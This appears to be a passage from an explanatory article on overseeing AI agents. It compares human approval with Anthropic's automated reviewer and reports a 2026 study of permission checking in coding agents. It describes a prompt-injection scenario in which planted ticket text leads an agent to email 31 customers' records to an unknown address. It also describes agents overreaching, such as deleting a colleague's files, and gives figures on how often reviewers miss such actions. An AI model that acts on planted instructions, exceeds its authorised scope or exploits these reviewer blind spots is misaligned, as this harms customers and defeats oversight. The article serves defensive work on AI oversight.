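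A company can measure its own catch rate the way Anthropic did, by occasionally adding a request that looks harmful but does nothing if approved. If reviewers refuse all 30 tests, the true miss rate could still be as high as 10%, so the testing has to continue for months. The tests should imitate subtle harmful requests as well as obvious ones.

### Automated review

If people catch so little, a company might let software approve actions instead. Anthropic made that the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, and the results of its experiment strongly support it. People refused 13.6% of the commands, while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline during long sessions.

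This reviewer checks tool calls in Anthropic's auto mode. It also sees the user's messages, but Anthropic removes the tool results and the agent's own explanations, so neither the text in T-4821 nor the agent's arguments can reach it directly. For the 09:04 email, it would see a request to deal with a ticket, followed by an attempt to send 31 customers' records to an unknown address. It could object on that basis without seeing the planted text.

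Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people who approve each action themselves may do different kinds of work. An outside test against planted instructions adds even less, because no attack succeeded with automated review on, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it.

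*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 jobs, such as cancelling tasks and deleting old files. When the agents tried to do more than they should have, their automated reviewers approved 54% of those actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. The reviewers also blocked between 10% and 37% of legitimate actions.

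These cases involved overreaching agents rather than prompt injections, and most of the requests were vague. In one case, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the agent tried to delete a colleague's. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the agent broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results. A human reviewer with the same information would also have had to guess.

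Yang and colleagues then added to each request a sentence stating what the agent was allowed to change. On the same 132 actions, the share that the reviewers wrongly approved fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. The reviewers also blocked less legitimate work. Switching to a stronger model had no such effect. One stronger Claude model appeared to improve, but only because the software counted its refusals to answer as blocks.

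Anthropic found a similar weakness in an earlier version of its reviewer, which missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

For the support agent, the company should first write down which customers, addresses and actions a ticket covers. An automated reviewer can check every request against that scope and block clear violations, but it shouldn't approve a high-impact action by itself. Uncertain cases go to a person, who now has few enough cases to read each one properly.

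This arrangement can still fail at the last step, when a person decides whether to approve the action. In one of Yan's groups, a model reviewed the actions first and passed all seven overreaching ones to the participants, who approved 46% of them. The software should therefore block any email that the automated reviewer finds to break a written rule, without asking a person to approve it. An employee with a good reason to send the email can send it from their own account.
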